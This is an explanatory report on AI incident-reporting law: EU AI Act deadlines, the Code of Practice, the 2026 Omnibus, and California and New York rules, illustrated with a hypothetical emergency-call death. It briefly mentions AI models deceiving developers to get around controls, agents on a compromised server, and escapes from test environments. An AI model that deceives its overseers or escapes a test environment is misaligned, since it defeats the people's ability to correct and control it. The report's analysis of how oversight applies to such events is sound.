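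AECL's letter applied "until further notice", so it set no deadline. A duty to review needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. If the date passes without new evidence, the developer should withdraw the claim and restrict any use that depends on it. This causes little disruption when the review is quick, and it prevents a temporary patch from becoming permanent just because nothing else has gone wrong yet.

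## Legal duties after a serious AI incident

Developers can extend the deadlines they set themselves for reassessing a claim, but the European Union's AI Act sets some deadlines that they cannot change. The Act has different rules for two groups of AI. *High-risk systems* are AI systems that have listed uses, such as hiring or sorting emergency calls, or that perform safety functions in regulated products such as lifts. *General-purpose models with systemic risk* are the most capable general models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes that the Act presumes a model is in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

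The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses a system in its work.

### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the list:

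- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. If a system ranks an emergency call too low and a dispatcher accepts the ranking, the dispatcher's part in the delay does not exclude the event.

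Parts of the list are hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that, to use the third item, a developer would have to find every relevant duty, decide what breaches it and work out what a breach looks like in its own data. They also object that developers have no threshold for when harm to health counts as serious. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms do set numerical thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, a failure longer than 24 hours or a loss above €100,000. Thresholds like these suit outages better than discrimination, because a biased hiring system could do serious harm while affecting only a few hundred people.

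The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on reporting. The Commission missed that deadline and released a draft for comment in September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It does not appear to have adopted a final version since. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins interprets the draft's examples as a sign that the Commission wants the duty to apply broadly. The draft does not cover the separate reporting duty for developers of the most capable models (European Commission, 2025).

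### High-risk systems

A provider must monitor its high-risk system for as long as people use it, following a written plan that is part of the system's technical documentation. The Commission was going to impose a standard form for these plans, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

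Deployers must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately and suspend use of a system they have reason to think is dangerous. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, in the country where the incident happened. *Article 73*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended law, gives the deadlines.

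| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
| Widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people in several countries) | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are the latest a provider may report. It must report as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the harm or, after a death, as soon as it suspects that the system caused it. The first report can be incomplete, so the provider must meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished.

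It is less clear when the period begins, because it runs from when someone becomes aware of the "serious incident", and an event is one only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider could argue that it was not aware of a serious incident until it had established the cause, which would reward slow investigation. A cautious provider would count from the day it learned of the harm.

After reporting the incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause, but it does not have to wait for their permission. This rule covers investigations, but the Act does not make clear whether it also covers emergency repairs, which can destroy just as much evidence. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt a compromised server in July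 2026, it wiped the message board that its agents had been using. A provider can preserve the evidence by saving a copy of the system and its logs before changing anything.

The European Commission's *Article 20* sets out the corrective actions. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately do one of four things, as appropriate:

- *bring it into conformity*, by correcting the fault
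- *withdraw* it, so that nobody else can obtain it
- *disable* it
- *recall* it from the people who already have it.

The provider must also tell distributors and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Article 20 applies when a system breaks the Act's rules, not whenever a safety claim turns out to be false. A system can meet every requirement in the Act and still hurt someone. A narrow fix can also bring a system back into conformity even if nobody has worked out which claim was wrong. The Act's risk management rules partly address this by requiring the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring. A conscientious provider would use that evaluation to re-examine its safety argument, but the Act does not require providers to have a structured argument.

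The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The law firm CMS notes that authorities can demand documents and, under certain conditions, source code, and can order a correction, withdrawal or recall. They can also require a company to address a risk from a system that complies with the Act, a case Article 20 does not cover.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

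Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents. They must report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that developers can follow to show that they comply, is more exact. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from these developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a developer that signs the code must send a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity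 breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective actions.

Signatories must also look for incidents by following news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the relevant information is often scattered, and that some of it may be gone by the time a developer hears of an incident. Developers therefore need to start keeping records before anything goes wrong, which is a good reason to reconsider deleting monitoring logs after 30 days.

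The code's most important provision for a safety argument concerns the *model report*, in which a developer justifies accepting a model's risks. The developer must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. OpenAI's framework words this condition almost identically. When the condition is met, the developer must also repeat its full risk assessment by identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

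This comes close to a legal duty to reopen the safety argument. The developer has to write down its reasons for thinking the model is safe enough, notice when events undermine them, and produce new ones. It does not have to repeat the parts of the old assessment that are "still appropriate", much as Kelly and McDermid's method leaves undamaged claims unchanged.

But the code does not require the developer to divide its justification into claims that an event could refute, so a developer could write a model report too vague for almost any incident to contradict. The developer also judges for itself whether the damage is "material". The code sets deadlines in days for reporting an incident, but no fixed deadline for finishing the reassessment, so the example developer could send every report on time and still be relying on its old detection claim months later.

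It might not even have to report the six-week fraud. Stolen money could count as "serious harm to property", but the Act doesn't specify an amount. The refuted detection claim would have been enough to require a report under Ortega's proposed regime.

Signatories must also review their whole safety framework every 12 months. They must do so sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that one of their models poses an unacceptable risk, even if the incident involved a similar model from another company. Anthropic's search of its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in is the kind of response this provision is meant to prompt.

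### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus postponed many of those rules but left other duties in force.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Applies, and the Commission can enforce it |
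| Correct reported misuse of systems that can make sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | Applies from 2 December |
| Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems (Article 73) | Not postponed by name, but has little or no practical effect yet |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems (Article 20) | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

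The Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not the Article 73 duty to report their incidents. Another provision largely resolves this mismatch, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same applies to new units of that design sold after those dates. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

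This exemption could encourage providers to patch a symptom rather than make a repair that addresses the false claim. For example, if a provider's old system seriously harms someone in 2028, a thorough redesign would bring the system under the whole Act, while a small patch might leave it exempt.

The new rule on sexual images works better. It bans a system from the market if people can readily make such images with it and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse". A provider that ignores reports of misuse therefore risks breaking the law, even if its safeguards looked adequate at release. The Omnibus takes account of how the provider released the system, so the maker of an open-source model may have to do less, because it cannot fix other people's copies.

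The Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, or order a recall, on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It does not appear to have published a decision against any developer over a serious incident. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that the AI Office's existing staff already faced constant urgent deadlines.

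The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The office can inspect premises in the EU, order access to a system and require the company to keep data. It can fine a company for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. It can make a company's promises binding, and reopen the case if the facts change materially. These powers would let it see logs that outsiders normally cannot. Unlike the American board that investigates air crashes, the office checks whether a company broke the Act, and a company can comply with the Act and still have a false safety argument.

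### One death under the rules

Suppose a company uses the example developer's general-purpose model to build software that ranks emergency calls, and first sells the software in January 2028. Ranking emergency calls is a listed high-risk use. Assume that the model counts as posing systemic risk and that its developer has signed the code. On 1 March 2028, the software gives low priority to a caller having a heart attack, and the caller dies.

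| Date in 2028 | What happens | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The ambulance service connects the death with the software, tells the company and stops using the ranking | Deployer |
| 6 March | The company sends the authority an incomplete report and tells the model's developer | Provider of the software |
| 13 March | Last day for the company's report, ten days after the ambulance service became aware | Provider of the software |
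| 13 March | Last day for the authority to take appropriate measures, seven days after it received the report | Authority |
| 16 March | Last day for the developer's first report to the AI Office, ten days after it learned of its model's involvement | Developer of the model |
| 13 April and 11 May | Updates, if the developer filed its first report on 16 March | Developer of the model |
| 14 July | Last day for the final report, if the developer resolves the incident on 15 May | Developer of the model |

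If the company had not replied by 4 March, the ambulance service would have had to make the report itself. The company must inform the authority before changing the software to see whether the error disappears.

Suppose the company finds that a recent update made the model worse at understanding callers who are short of breath. It could comply with Article 20 by returning to the older version. If the model developer's report relied on a claim that updates do not degrade the model in this way, the developer would have to decide whether the death had materially undermined its justification and, if so, repeat its risk assessment.

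If the same death had happened in December 2026, only the model's developer would clearly have had to report it under the AI Act, because the software would have been on the market before the high-risk rules began. Health care or product liability laws might still have applied to the company and the ambulance service.

### California and New York

Two American states have passed comparable laws for developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to SB 53, applies from 1 January 2027.

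| | EU rules for general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Four kinds of serious harm | "Critical safety incidents", most of which require harm | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Power to correct | The Commission can order restrictions or a recall | Financial penalties through the attorney general | Financial penalties through the attorney general |

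California's thresholds are easier to apply than the EU's, but they leave out many harms. Gomez and colleagues report that a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to meet them. They give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both thresholds. The law also has no provision for adding up smaller incidents with the same cause.

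New York's deadline is the shortest of the three for most incidents, but neither state has created a regulator that can order a developer to withdraw a model. This limits the value of a fast report, because the developer decides what to change unless a court intervenes.

### Near misses and internal tests

Harm triggers nearly all these duties. If the example developer's monitoring team stopped a serious attack before it caused harm, the developer would probably not have to report anything. Gomez and colleagues find only one trigger in California's law that does not require confirmed harm: a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. In the EU, a breach of fundamental rights can trigger a duty before anyone shows what damage it did. The Code of Practice requires signatories to consider near misses when they assess risks, but that requirement does not include reporting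 them to anyone outside the company.

There are reasons not to require reports of near misses. A large developer could have thousands, and a company that must report everything it finds may search less thoroughly. Aviation dealt with the second problem by protecting the people who report. The code offers much less protection, stating only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether even this principle will hold in practice.

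A short list of reportable near misses would avoid most of the extra work. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. The theft of a model's parameters meets all three conditions, including the last, because the developer sees the theft but will probably never see what the thief does with them. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches appears to cover such a theft, but California's law, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, requires a report only after death, injury or property damage.

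Incidents during a developer's own tests are harder to classify. Article 73 covers only systems on the EU market, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before release. But *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for reports when "the development or use" of a model with systemic risk causes a serious incident. The code's reporting duties also cover a model's whole life, including development. The most natural reading is that a developer must report a testing incident if it involves a model already on the market, but perhaps not if it involves one that nobody outside the company has used.

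The Hugging Face break-in involved models in both categories, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released. If the code's five-day limit applied, it ran from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered the connection, to 25 July. OpenAI made its first public statement on 21 July, so it could easily have met that deadline.

The May and June warnings fall into both gaps because they arose in OpenAI's own work and nobody had noticed any serious harm. A rule requiring developers to report any escape from a test environment, harmful or not, would have covered them.
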